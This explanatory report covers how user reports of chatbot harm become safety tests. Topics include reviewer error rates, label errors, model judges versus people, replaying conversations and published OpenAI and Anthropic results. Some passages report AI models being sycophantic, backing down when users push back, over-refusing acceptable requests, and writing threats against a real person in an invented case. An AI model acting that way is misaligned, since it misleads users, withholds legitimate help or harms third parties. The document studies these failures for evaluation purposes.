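Suppose that a developer receives 10,000 reports and that 5% of them, or 500, are true. A reviewer confirms 90% of the true reports and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The reviewer seems fairly accurate, but there are nineteen false reports for every true one. The result is 450 true cases and 475 false ones, so only 49% of the confirmed cases are correct. In general, if p is the share of reports that are true, r the share of true reports that the reviewer confirms, and f the share of false reports that the reviewer confirms, then:

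share correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The false-positive rate, f, matters more when violations are rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of items are violations, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

Now a second reviewer with the same error rates independently checks the 925 confirmed cases, and the developer keeps only those that both reviewers confirm. This leaves 405 true cases and about 24 false ones, so 94% are correct, but the developer has now lost 95 of the 500 true cases.

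| Rule for keeping a report | True cases kept | False cases kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer confirms it | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Both of two reviewers confirm it | 405 | About 24 | 94% |
| At least two of three reviewers confirm it | 486 | About 69 | 88% |

A majority of three loses only 14 true cases, but it takes much more reading because at least two people have to read every one of the 10,000 reports. The two-reviewer rule needs a second reading of only 925.

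All of these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every report, but some reports are harder than others. A reviewer who catches 90% of true cases might catch 97.5% of 400 clear ones and only 60% of 100 ambiguous ones. After two reviews, the developer would lose about 20 clear cases and 64 ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous fifth of the true cases would make up about three quarters of the losses.

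The same thing happens with false reports. Suppose that 500 of the 9,500 false reports look like violations and fool a reviewer half the time, while the other 9,000 fool one only 2.5% of the time. One reviewer still confirms 475 false reports. But two reviewers now both confirm about 131 instead of 24, and the share of confirmed cases that are correct falls from 94% to 76%.

Reviewers who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistake. If the rule on threats doesn't mention fiction, two reviewers may both wrongly confirm a scene from a crime novel as a threat. They may also both lack the earlier message in which the user mentioned the novel. Adding reviewers with the same training and transcript won't necessarily correct the error.

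Pinterest's results suggest that real reviewers often make the same mistakes. Tian and colleagues tested people and models on adult content and published only the differences from a single ordinary reviewer. One model caught 22.6 percentage points more of the violations than that reviewer, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of them. If three people with that miss rate erred independently, their majority vote would miss about 13%, an improvement of nearly 10 points. The actual improvement was 4 points. Independent errors could explain a gain that small only if a single reviewer missed about 42% of violations.

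Mistakes also appear to cluster near the boundary of a rule. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's experts typically find borderline material when they examine posts that the company's labelling model wrongly marked as violations.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high harm. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets contain too many obvious cases and too few ambiguous ones, where systems are most likely to fail. Discarding every case on which reviewers disagree, as Choi and colleagues did with 30 RICoTA screenshots, worsens this imbalance.

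### Letting a classifier choose

A developer can also skip the human check and let a classifier choose the cases, as OpenAI did in 2024 in one of its tests of o1, an early reasoning model. It took the 200 WildChat conversations in each moderation category whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. thezvi describes these in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* as "The easiest real-world examples we could possibly find."

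The criticism is plausible because the classifier gives its highest scores to the messages it is most certain about. Those are likely to be blatant, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests is likely to recognise them too. According to thezvi, the only score below 90% in that group of tests was GPT-4o's on a different set, which OpenAI had deliberately made difficult.

Taking 200 from each category kept one category from dominating the sample. Most of WildChat's flagged messages are sexual, so the highest scores overall might have come almost entirely from that category. But the score rates only the user's message, so it doesn't show whether the original chatbot's reply did any harm. It also can't distinguish a hateful request from a request to explain or translate hateful text, unless the classifier has learned the difference.

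### When the label is wrong

Label errors in a test can give a worse model a higher score. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests marked "must refuse", but 50 of them are acceptable. A perfect model refuses the other 950 and answers these 50, so it scores 95%, while a model that refuses everything scores 100%. A model that refuses all the harmful requests and half of the acceptable ones scores 97.5%.

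Errors of this size matter most when models score high. If two models score 95% and 97%, the second may be safer, or it may just refuse more of the mislabelled requests. Testers can find out which by reading the cases where the models differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a real case of what Berlin and Swanda call harmful content without harmful intent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hate category of the Production Benchmarks, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. A score of 1 would mean that none of a model's replies broke the policy. OpenAI investigated and found that GPT-5.5's score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests do not break its policies.

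The card's table still shows 0.868, with the explanation in a note below it. Anyone who copied only the number would conclude that GPT-5.5 handles hate worse than its predecessor. OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate a falling score, but testers have less reason to investigate a high one, so label errors that make a model look better may go unnoticed for longer. Checking a random sample of passes as well as failures would help find them.

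### Judging with and without the policy

Reviewers can apply a written policy, which measures whether a model follows its developer's rules. If they instead use their own sense of what is dangerous, they can also reveal that the rules differ from what other people consider safe.

Yuan and colleagues used both approaches to test safe-completion training, which rewards a reply for being as helpful as the policy allows. Older training taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training was designed partly for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

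The researchers compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in the kind of safety training they received. The second pair was o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions. These two also differed in many other ways. Autograders with access to the policy scored replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

For the human study, the researchers drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool. Three to five outside reviewers judged each comparison. They saw the prompt and two unlabelled replies in random order, but not OpenAI's policy. They rated the safety of each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), chose the more helpful one, and said which better balanced helping the user and avoiding harm.

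Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe (a rating of 2 or 3), compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

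The autograders had also favoured safe completions, rating GPT-5 Thinking's replies to dual-use prompts as safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. This agreement between people and autograders makes it less likely that OpenAI's models had only got better at following OpenAI's own rules. But the comparison uses averages, so the people and the autograders could have ranked the models in the same order while disagreeing about many individual replies. That would be a problem for an abuse dataset, in which every case needs a correct label.

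People working without a policy also seem to miss some of what specialists notice. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Google's safety experts, who write the guidelines for such ratings, also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts saw a safety problem and the majority did not; in 4%, only the majority saw one. The crowd had some guidance, since it answered detailed questions about harm, bias and misinformation, but it lacked the experts' training and knowledge of the rules.

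Giving reviewers a policy does little to make them agree if the policy is vague. Berlin and Swanda had one model classify 392 conversations under several definitions, including four published by companies and other organisations, and compared the results with human labels. For non-violent crime, any two of these sets of labels differed on between 209 and 587 conversations per 1,000, because the definitions left too much open about what counted as a crime. For hate speech, which has a narrower definition, they differed on only 3 to 20 per 1,000.

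A longer policy can answer more of these questions, but people may stop following it. Berlin and Swanda's definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines. They gave three people and three language models the same long definitions and counted how often each group failed to agree unanimously on harmful intent. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. For harassment, the rates were almost equal, at 43 for the people and 38 for the models.

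Berlin and Swanda read all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed. They found two common mistakes by annotators. Some put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, but did not also mark it as non-violent crime. Others reacted to alarming words without applying the rule, for instance by flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target. More training might fix the second mistake, but the definitions change often and annotators would need retraining each time.

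### Disagreement between groups of raters

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement among raters. Raters may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. The first requires better training, the second a clearer policy, and the third a decision about whose view should count. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases but doesn't show which cause applies.

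Asking raters to explain their decisions is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached them. Oesterling and colleagues instead built a simple model of each rater. A program first identifies which of 483 concepts, such as weapons or drugs, appear in a text. The model then learns from the rater's past labels which concepts, alone or together, lead that person to call something unsafe. In tests on language models acting as raters, these models predicted the labels with more than 80% accuracy. Comparing them can show that one rater objects to any mention of a weapon and another only to certain combinations. It is still hard to separate an ambiguous policy from a difference in values, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

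Different groups of raters can judge the same reply differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites research in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. Conservative and Black participants rated the replies higher for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did. If one group makes up most of the raters, it can outvote the people most exposed to a harm. In the invented case, a panel in which nobody had been stalked might judge a message harmless because it contained no explicit threat.

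These differences explain only part of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, people who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But a model that used only raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the traits were allowed to interact. The features of the prompt explained about 27%. Some traits mattered more for particular subjects. For example, raters' political affiliation affected how much weight they gave to harm to children.

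A model wrote the *PluriHarms* prompts, and Li and colleagues deliberately selected many borderline ones, so the percentages may not apply to real abuse reports. They do suggest that recruiting a balanced panel won't remove disagreement on its own. Aroyo and colleagues found something similar with DICES, where a diverse panel disagreed a great deal and some characteristics mattered more than others. Because they released every individual rating, other researchers can see how people disagreed and try other ways of combining their votes, which isn't possible with a dataset that has only one final label per case.

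A developer still needs a verdict on each case before it can score a model. It can apply its policy to reach one and keep the individual ratings alongside it, much as Cercas Curry and colleagues kept every rating in *ConvAbuse*. It can then group the cases with divided ratings separately and treat a failure on one of them as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that the model did wrong.

### Can models replace human reviewers?

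Language models already do much of the reviewing because they are faster and cheaper than people. Pinterest cut its labelling costs by more than 90%, according to Dobi and colleagues. Using models also reduces staff's exposure to disturbing material. Whether the models are accurate enough depends on the task.

In some studies, models compare well with human reviewers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot replies showed particular violations, and a model agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with one another. On 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

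Other results are much worse. For *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 208 instances in which an AI agent might have broken one of four policies, and they disagreed about only one instance. A model judge marked 77% of the instances as violations, while the researchers marked 20%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. On one policy that the researchers classed as critical, every violation it reported was false. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) falls between these extremes. One person and an automated pipeline chose the same label for 72 of 105 replies.

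| Work | Items compared | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 replies | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 replies | Not comparable | κ = 0.64 |
| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | 105 replies | One rater only | 68.6%, κ = 0.56 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 30 agent runs | 90%, κ = 0.52 | 80%, κ = 0.14 |
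| *PROBE* | 208 instances | Over 99% | About 40%, near chance |

The table shows that a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. It can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks, labels and judges all differ. The two reviewers in *PROBE* agreed almost perfectly, so an unclear task is unlikely to explain the model's failure there. But both had worked on the research, and outside reviewers might have agreed less.

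Several models can also agree and still be wrong. For *StereoTales* (2026), people and 23 language models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. For a typical stereotype, the models' ratings varied less than the people's. Google's Gemini and Gemma models consistently rated the stereotypes as less harmful than people did, while several OpenAI models rated them about as harmful or slightly more so. A panel of one company's models could therefore look reliable because its ratings agree, but still be too lenient.

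Models used as judges sometimes apply different standards for what is unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one model marked most replies in one test category as unsafe because, by its standard, a chatbot shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields at all. Other models judged the same replies more leniently.

Berlin and Swanda make the strongest case for replacing people with models. They argue that models can use a long definition in full for every case and apply it more faithfully than people do. Their results support this, but the comparison may favour the models, because they refine each definition by finding conversations on which models disagree and rewriting the relevant passages. Models that agree under the refined definition can also still be wrong. In a sample of the remaining disagreements between leading models, most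 cases were ambiguous. Many involved role-play about real people, or slurs in educational material. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

Pinterest's results show how much the kind of error matters. On adult content, GPT-5 with one set of instructions was slightly more accurate than a single ordinary reviewer, but its false-positive rate was 16.5 percentage points higher. Adding that difference to the 5% false-positive rate in the example of 10,000 reports would let through about 2,040 false cases instead of 475. Dobi and colleagues later got better results with a majority vote of three newer models. On both kinds of content they tested, the vote's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was within 2 points of a single reviewer's. A majority vote of three people still did better, scoring about 3 points above the single reviewer.

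More capable models also seem to judge severity better. Sheahan compared three generations of OpenAI models with human experts on a mix of real conversations and red-teaming. The newer models' severity scores were closer to the experts', and they found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms. The newest of the three was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

None of these comparisons tested whether a model can establish that a reported exchange took place. Establishing this depends on company records and other evidence outside the transcript. In the *Doe* lawsuit, the relevant evidence allegedly included a victim's complaint and the man's emails to OpenAI. A model or human reviewer given only one flagged conversation would have seen neither.

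Pinterest still uses people to check the models. Before it relies on a model to measure a new kind of violation, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people and with labels from experts. Once the system is running, people review a random part of each day's sample. Much of this checking has to cover harmless posts that the model might wrongly flag, because when violations are rare, measuring a small false-positive rate takes many such posts.

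## How is a verified case turned into a test, and what have such tests found?

Once reviewers have confirmed a report, engineers can treat it much like a software bug report. When someone reports a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces it, changes its safeguards and tests them again. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned. Programmers call this regression testing. The man's conversation in the invented case needs more preparation than most jailbreaks, because the harm built up over four replies and the transcript contains details about a real woman.

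### Preparing and replaying the case

The first step is de-identification, which can accidentally change the case. Some definitions of harassment count a threat only if it has an identifiable target. If software replaces the woman's name with a blank, an autograder using such a definition might pass a reply it should fail. Using a consistent false name avoids this problem. De-identification can also cause false alarms. When OpenAI replayed de-identified conversations with GPT-5.5, the rate of apparently fabricated facts went up. The company suspects its de-identification software caused some of these, and that it may have affected GPT-5.5 and the older model differently.

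Engineers then decide where to cut the conversation. The fourth reply contained the threats, so the obvious choice is to keep everything up to the man's fourth request, with the first three replies prefilled, and have the new model answer that request. If they also keep the threatening reply and add a request for another like it, they test whether the model can stop after it appears to have written threats. If they keep only the man's first message, almost any model will pass, because that request was harmless. One case can therefore produce an easy test or a very hard one, so a score means little unless the testers report where they cut.

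Because replies vary from one attempt to the next, testers should collect several for each case. They can report the average share that pass, or they can count a case as passed only if every reply passes. If a model fails on a share q of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing all n of them is:

chance of passing every time = (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that fails 2% of the time has an 82% chance of passing ten attempts in a row, but only a 36% chance of passing fifty. OpenAI uses the strict rule in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, where a model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attacks. That makes sense for misuse, since an attacker who fails can try again. The average pass rate is more informative for cases involving a person in distress, who will probably see only one reply.

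Testers should rerun the old model too. Suppose the old model writes threats in one out of five replies to the man's conversation, and the case is in the dataset because he happened to get one of them. The old model would then pass 80% of the time on a rerun. A new model that also passes 80% of the time is no better, although it would seem to have fixed most of a known failure if testers ran it alone.

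An autograder then scores the replies, and its strictness affects the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a model that declined to name a dose of an illegal drug but explained how to inject it more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately conservative, so it flagged many such replies for their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A tester who thinks such advice is good practice would score the same replies higher.

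The last step is to add acceptable requests to test for over-refusal. The closest match for the man's case would keep his first three exchanges and change only the fourth request, perhaps to ask for a polite message about collecting his belongings. A model that reacts only to the mood of the conversation would refuse both versions.

Published tests usually match harmful and acceptable requests by topic instead. Anthropic's acceptable requests cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones. Its election test has 300 harmful and 300 acceptable prompts, based on patterns in real use. Its test for coding agents runs 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable or dual-use ones ten times each. In that test, Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious attempts and completed 98.4% of the others.

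### Testing the model alone or the whole product

The replies people get in ChatGPT or Claude.ai depend on the model, the system prompt and other software that may block them. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Other systems scan conversations or look for unsafe patterns across several of them.

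Testers can replay a case on the model alone or on the product with some or all of these protections. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without them, to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough. Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 both ways. It uses the API, which other companies use to build on the model, with no system prompt, and it uses Claude.ai with a near-final system prompt. The harmful and acceptable requests in these tests are synthetic, and simulated users supply the long conversations.

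| Test of Fable 5.1 | Model alone | With the Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single acceptable requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Long conversations on child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Long conversations on elections: appropriate throughout | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

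The system prompt makes the most difference in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it makes no clear difference in those about elections. It also causes a few refusals of acceptable requests.

The choice of test setup can change which model looks safer. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared, almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5. On Claude.ai, it scored about one point higher than Opus 5. Someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager or a relative needs the Claude.ai results, while a company choosing a model for its own app needs the results without a system prompt, unless it writes its own safety instructions.

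Neither column covers the whole product, because Anthropic ran these tests without its real-time classifiers or later monitoring. OpenAI's tests for under-18s come closer to what users experience, since OpenAI ran them on Astra with its teen protections switched on.

Testing the model without the product around it also shows which of the two needs fixing. Anthropic's policy experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, though always in replies that discouraged it. Before launch, the company changed the Claude.ai system prompt to steer the model away from this, which partly fixed the problem for Claude.ai users. The model itself still had the tendency, which a test of Claude.ai alone might have missed, and Anthropic advises companies that use the API to add similar protections.

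Some reported failures can't be checked with either kind of test. Replaying the chats in the *Doe* lawsuit could show whether a newer model would still write the reports about the woman, but not whether OpenAI's staff would handle her complaint better.

### What happens after the new reply

A replay usually ends after one reply. If the new model declines to write the threats and suggests that the man stop contacting his former partner, the transcript can't show how he would respond. He might give up, argue, say it's for a novel, or start again in a new chat. Any message he sent next in the real conversation was a response to threats that the new model never wrote, so adding it after the new reply would make little sense.

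Simulated users are meant to fill this gap. At Anthropic, policy experts write a description of a user, including a persona, goals and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user in the tests of Fable 5.1. A new set of tests on political influence campaigns has sixteen such descriptions, each used for ten conversations. The simulated users reveal their deceptive purpose gradually, and the tested model fails if it gives even partial help.

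Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test of one reply could catch the first problem but would probably miss the second, unless the old transcript included a refusal.

OpenAI began using simulated users to test its models on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot), partly because models were already scoring near the maximum on its earlier tests. In the mental health conversations, 75.3% of GPT-5.1's messages complied with policy, compared with 97.5% of GPT-5.2's and 98.1% of GPT-5.5's. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 scored 93.7%, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4.

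These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 60% for long conversations about self-harm, because OpenAI counts acceptable messages, while Anthropic counts conversations in which the model behaved well throughout. If each conversation contained ten replies, and each reply had an independent 93.7% chance of being acceptable, only about 52% of conversations would be free of violations. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share higher, but a score of 93.7% by one method could easily correspond to about 60% by the other.

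Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the new model with real users. Perhaps the simulated users, who are designed to be adversarial, pushed Sol in ways that few real people do. The live trial may also have been too small to detect a rise in rare bad replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

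Fixed transcripts allow a fairer comparison between models because every model receives exactly the same input. In a simulation, one model may score lower because its simulated user happened to push harder. Testers could combine the methods by replaying a real conversation up to the cut and having a simulated user continue from there, although the later messages would still be invented.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

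OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of challenging prompts, are among the best-documented tests built from real failures. The table gives selected results from OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026), where a score of 1 is perfect. Luna is the smallest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Category | GPT-5.4, both reports | GPT-5.5, April report | GPT-5.5, July report | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
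|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.585 |
| Help with violent crime | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.940 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.954 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.944 |

Gore shows the clearest decline. Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585, and OpenAI names gore as the one exception to its finding that the new models perform much like earlier ones. The category covers graphic or gratuitous description, so a model can fail without helping anyone commit an assault. OpenAI called the category "violence" until July, when it chose a name less likely to be confused with help for violent crime.

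The gore test also seems to be small. Every gore score in the two reports is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that each rests on about 65 graded replies. If so, GPT-5.5 failed 13 times in the July report and Sol 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Luna's 27 failures are harder to attribute to chance. The extremism scores fit a set of 53 replies, so GPT-5.5's fall from a perfect score to 0.925 would come from four failures.

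The August results make chance a less likely explanation for the worse scores on gore. OpenAI compared new versions of Sol and Luna with a different predecessor, the faster model that had been running in ChatGPT, and both were again significantly worse on gore. Sol was also worse on disallowed sexual content. OpenAI added a filter to keep graphic sexual material from reaching users, so here too the score for the model alone suggests a worse result than users see.

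Comparisons across the two reports are less reliable than they look in the table. GPT-5.5's self-harm score was 0.959 in April and 0.917 in July. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of older models, that results vary between runs, and that policies, autograders and datasets change over time. GPT-5.4's scores, however, are identical to three decimal places in every category the reports share. OpenAI appears to have copied them from one report to the next while measuring GPT-5.5 again. On self-harm, Sol looks worse than GPT-5.4 and than GPT-5.5 did in April, but better than GPT-5.5 did in July. The July comparison is the most reliable of these, since the two models were probably tested under the same conditions.

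The hate category shows the same problem more clearly. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, a result that OpenAI traced to acceptable translation requests, and 0.822 on a separate harassment test. By July, OpenAI had merged the two categories, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the merged one. No average of 0.868 and 0.822 could reach 1.000, so something besides the merger must have changed. OpenAI may have removed the translation requests, revised its autograder or tested a different version of the model. GPT-5.4's score in the merged category is still 0.943, the same as its earlier score on hate alone.

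Results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are more encouraging. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed Sol in all of its safety evaluations. The measure, which OpenAI renamed "safe completion rate", now covers a model's actions as well as its words. A related set of tests uses difficult examples from real conversations in which the model can operate connected services.

OpenAI also checked Astra, Sol's successor, for over-refusal, using legitimate requests about sensitive subjects. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings, so greater caution alone doesn't explain why it was safer.

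It is less clear how much of this improvement concerns real cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra responds more safely to challenging requests, but these come from both production traffic and human red-teaming. OpenAI also reports gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends, as with the man in the invented case. OpenAI designed these conversations to mimic high-risk situations and tested the model on them with and without a safeguard that passes it warning signs from a user's other conversations.

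### Conversations that users flagged for factual errors

Another of OpenAI's tests starts from user reports of factual errors rather than abuse. OpenAI takes de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for such errors and has newer models answer them. The company says these cases are especially prone to error and don't represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI reports both the share of individual claims that are wrong and the share of replies that contain at least one error. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per reply.

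For example, suppose an older model makes ten claims per reply, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. About 65% of its replies will contain at least one error. A newer model reduces the chance of error per claim by 23%, to 7.7%, but makes twelve claims per reply, so about 62% of its replies will still contain an error. The improvement helps someone who checks a single fact much more than someone who relies on the whole reply.

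The August test used the same kind of material. OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts: ordinary conversations with many factual claims, conversations flagged by users, and medical, legal and financial questions where mistakes could have serious consequences. A model with web access graded the replies. Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. Luna achieved a similar reduction on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% on the ordinary and flagged conversations.

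Neither measure shows whether the new model repeats the mistake that the user reported. A reply that corrected a wrong date but invented a quotation would still count as containing an error. If a reply repeated the wrong date but got everything else right, it would score very well on individual claims. To measure repetition, testers would need to know which claim the user objected to, confirm that the user was right, and check whether the new reply repeats the claim. A rating of a whole conversation doesn't show which claim was wrong, so someone would have to identify it from the user's comment, if there is one.

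Users flagged these conversations, but OpenAI doesn't describe any human check of the flags. Mistaken flags matter less here than they would in an abuse dataset, because the grader looks for errors in each new reply, whether or not the user's original complaint was correct. They would still make the set easier, since some of the conversations would never have caused an error.

### Anthropic's stress tests

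Anthropic's prefilled tests come closest to replaying reports of harm. In December 2025, Anthropic published results for conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%. *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), an outside summary of Anthropic's post, notes that Opus 4.5's score was originally given as 70%, which would have put it slightly behind Sonnet 4.5.

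These percentages measure how well a newer model notices problems and changes course in conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Anthropic says the test doesn't show how well Claude responds from the start of a conversation.

All the models did far better on synthetic single messages. Anthropic wrote messages that showed a clear risk, such as one from a person in crisis asking about methods of self-harm, and gave each to the models without any earlier conversation. It also tested the models on longer conversations.

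| Test on suicide and self-harm: appropriate replies | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single synthetic messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer test conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the family, scored 99.3% on the synthetic single messages. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are only 1.4 points apart on those messages but 55 points apart on the prefilled conversations, so the conversations separate these two models better. That gap doesn't by itself show that real cases reveal failures that synthetic ones miss.

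But the two tests differ in too many ways to show that using real conversations caused the lower score. The single messages are synthetic, short, clear and free of earlier mistakes, while the prefilled conversations are real, longer and often ambiguous, and may contain bad replies. Users also chose which conversations to share, and any of these differences could lower the score. Even without prefilled replies, Opus 4.1's score dropped sharply on the longer test conversations, to 56%. Opus 4.5 did better on the prefilled conversations than on those longer test conversations, so real cases aren't harder for every model.

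A cleaner comparison would change one thing at a time. Testers could cut each real conversation at two points, before the first bad reply and after it. The difference in scores between the two versions would show how much the old model's mistakes matter. Testers could then have a writer produce synthetic conversations of the same length, on the same subjects and with similar mistakes, and compare those with the real ones. If the scores still differed, something about how real people write would be a plausible explanation.

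Anthropic used the same method to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but this time it used a broad set of older conversations and did not select those with bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some conversations may have contained little or nothing to correct, so it isn't clear what a good score would be. The scores also shouldn't be compared with the 91% for suicide and self-harm.

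The same models did very well when another Claude model played the user. In these simulated conversations, which lasted for dozens of exchanges, all three scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. A company that tested only with simulated users might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic acknowledged that the prefilled results left "significant room for improvement" and suggested that they reflect a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Higher scores may therefore have come with a somewhat worse experience for users, so a sycophancy test also needs an equivalent of acceptable requests, namely conversations in which the user is right and the model should simply agree.

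Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) repeated the company's test with a better choice of cases. Researchers selected conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic when giving personal advice. They gave part of each conversation to Opus 4.7 and to Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, and graded the next reply. Both models were less sycophantic than their predecessors, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

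In one of the conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That answer depends on what the user had said earlier, so a test that used only the last message couldn't have produced it.

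Real conversations had also shaped the training. The researchers had found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. They identified the ways people pushed back and trained the new models on synthetic relationship scenarios that imitated them. The test cases probably contain many of the same kinds of pushback, so the improvement may look larger than it would on unfamiliar kinds. But the models also improved on other personal subjects, although the synthetic scenarios were all about relationships. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because model generations differ in many other ways.

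Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and researchers manually verified a small subset of its decisions, using conversations that users had allowed them to review. Users shared the test's conversations by giving either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so some of them may have been happy with the flattery.

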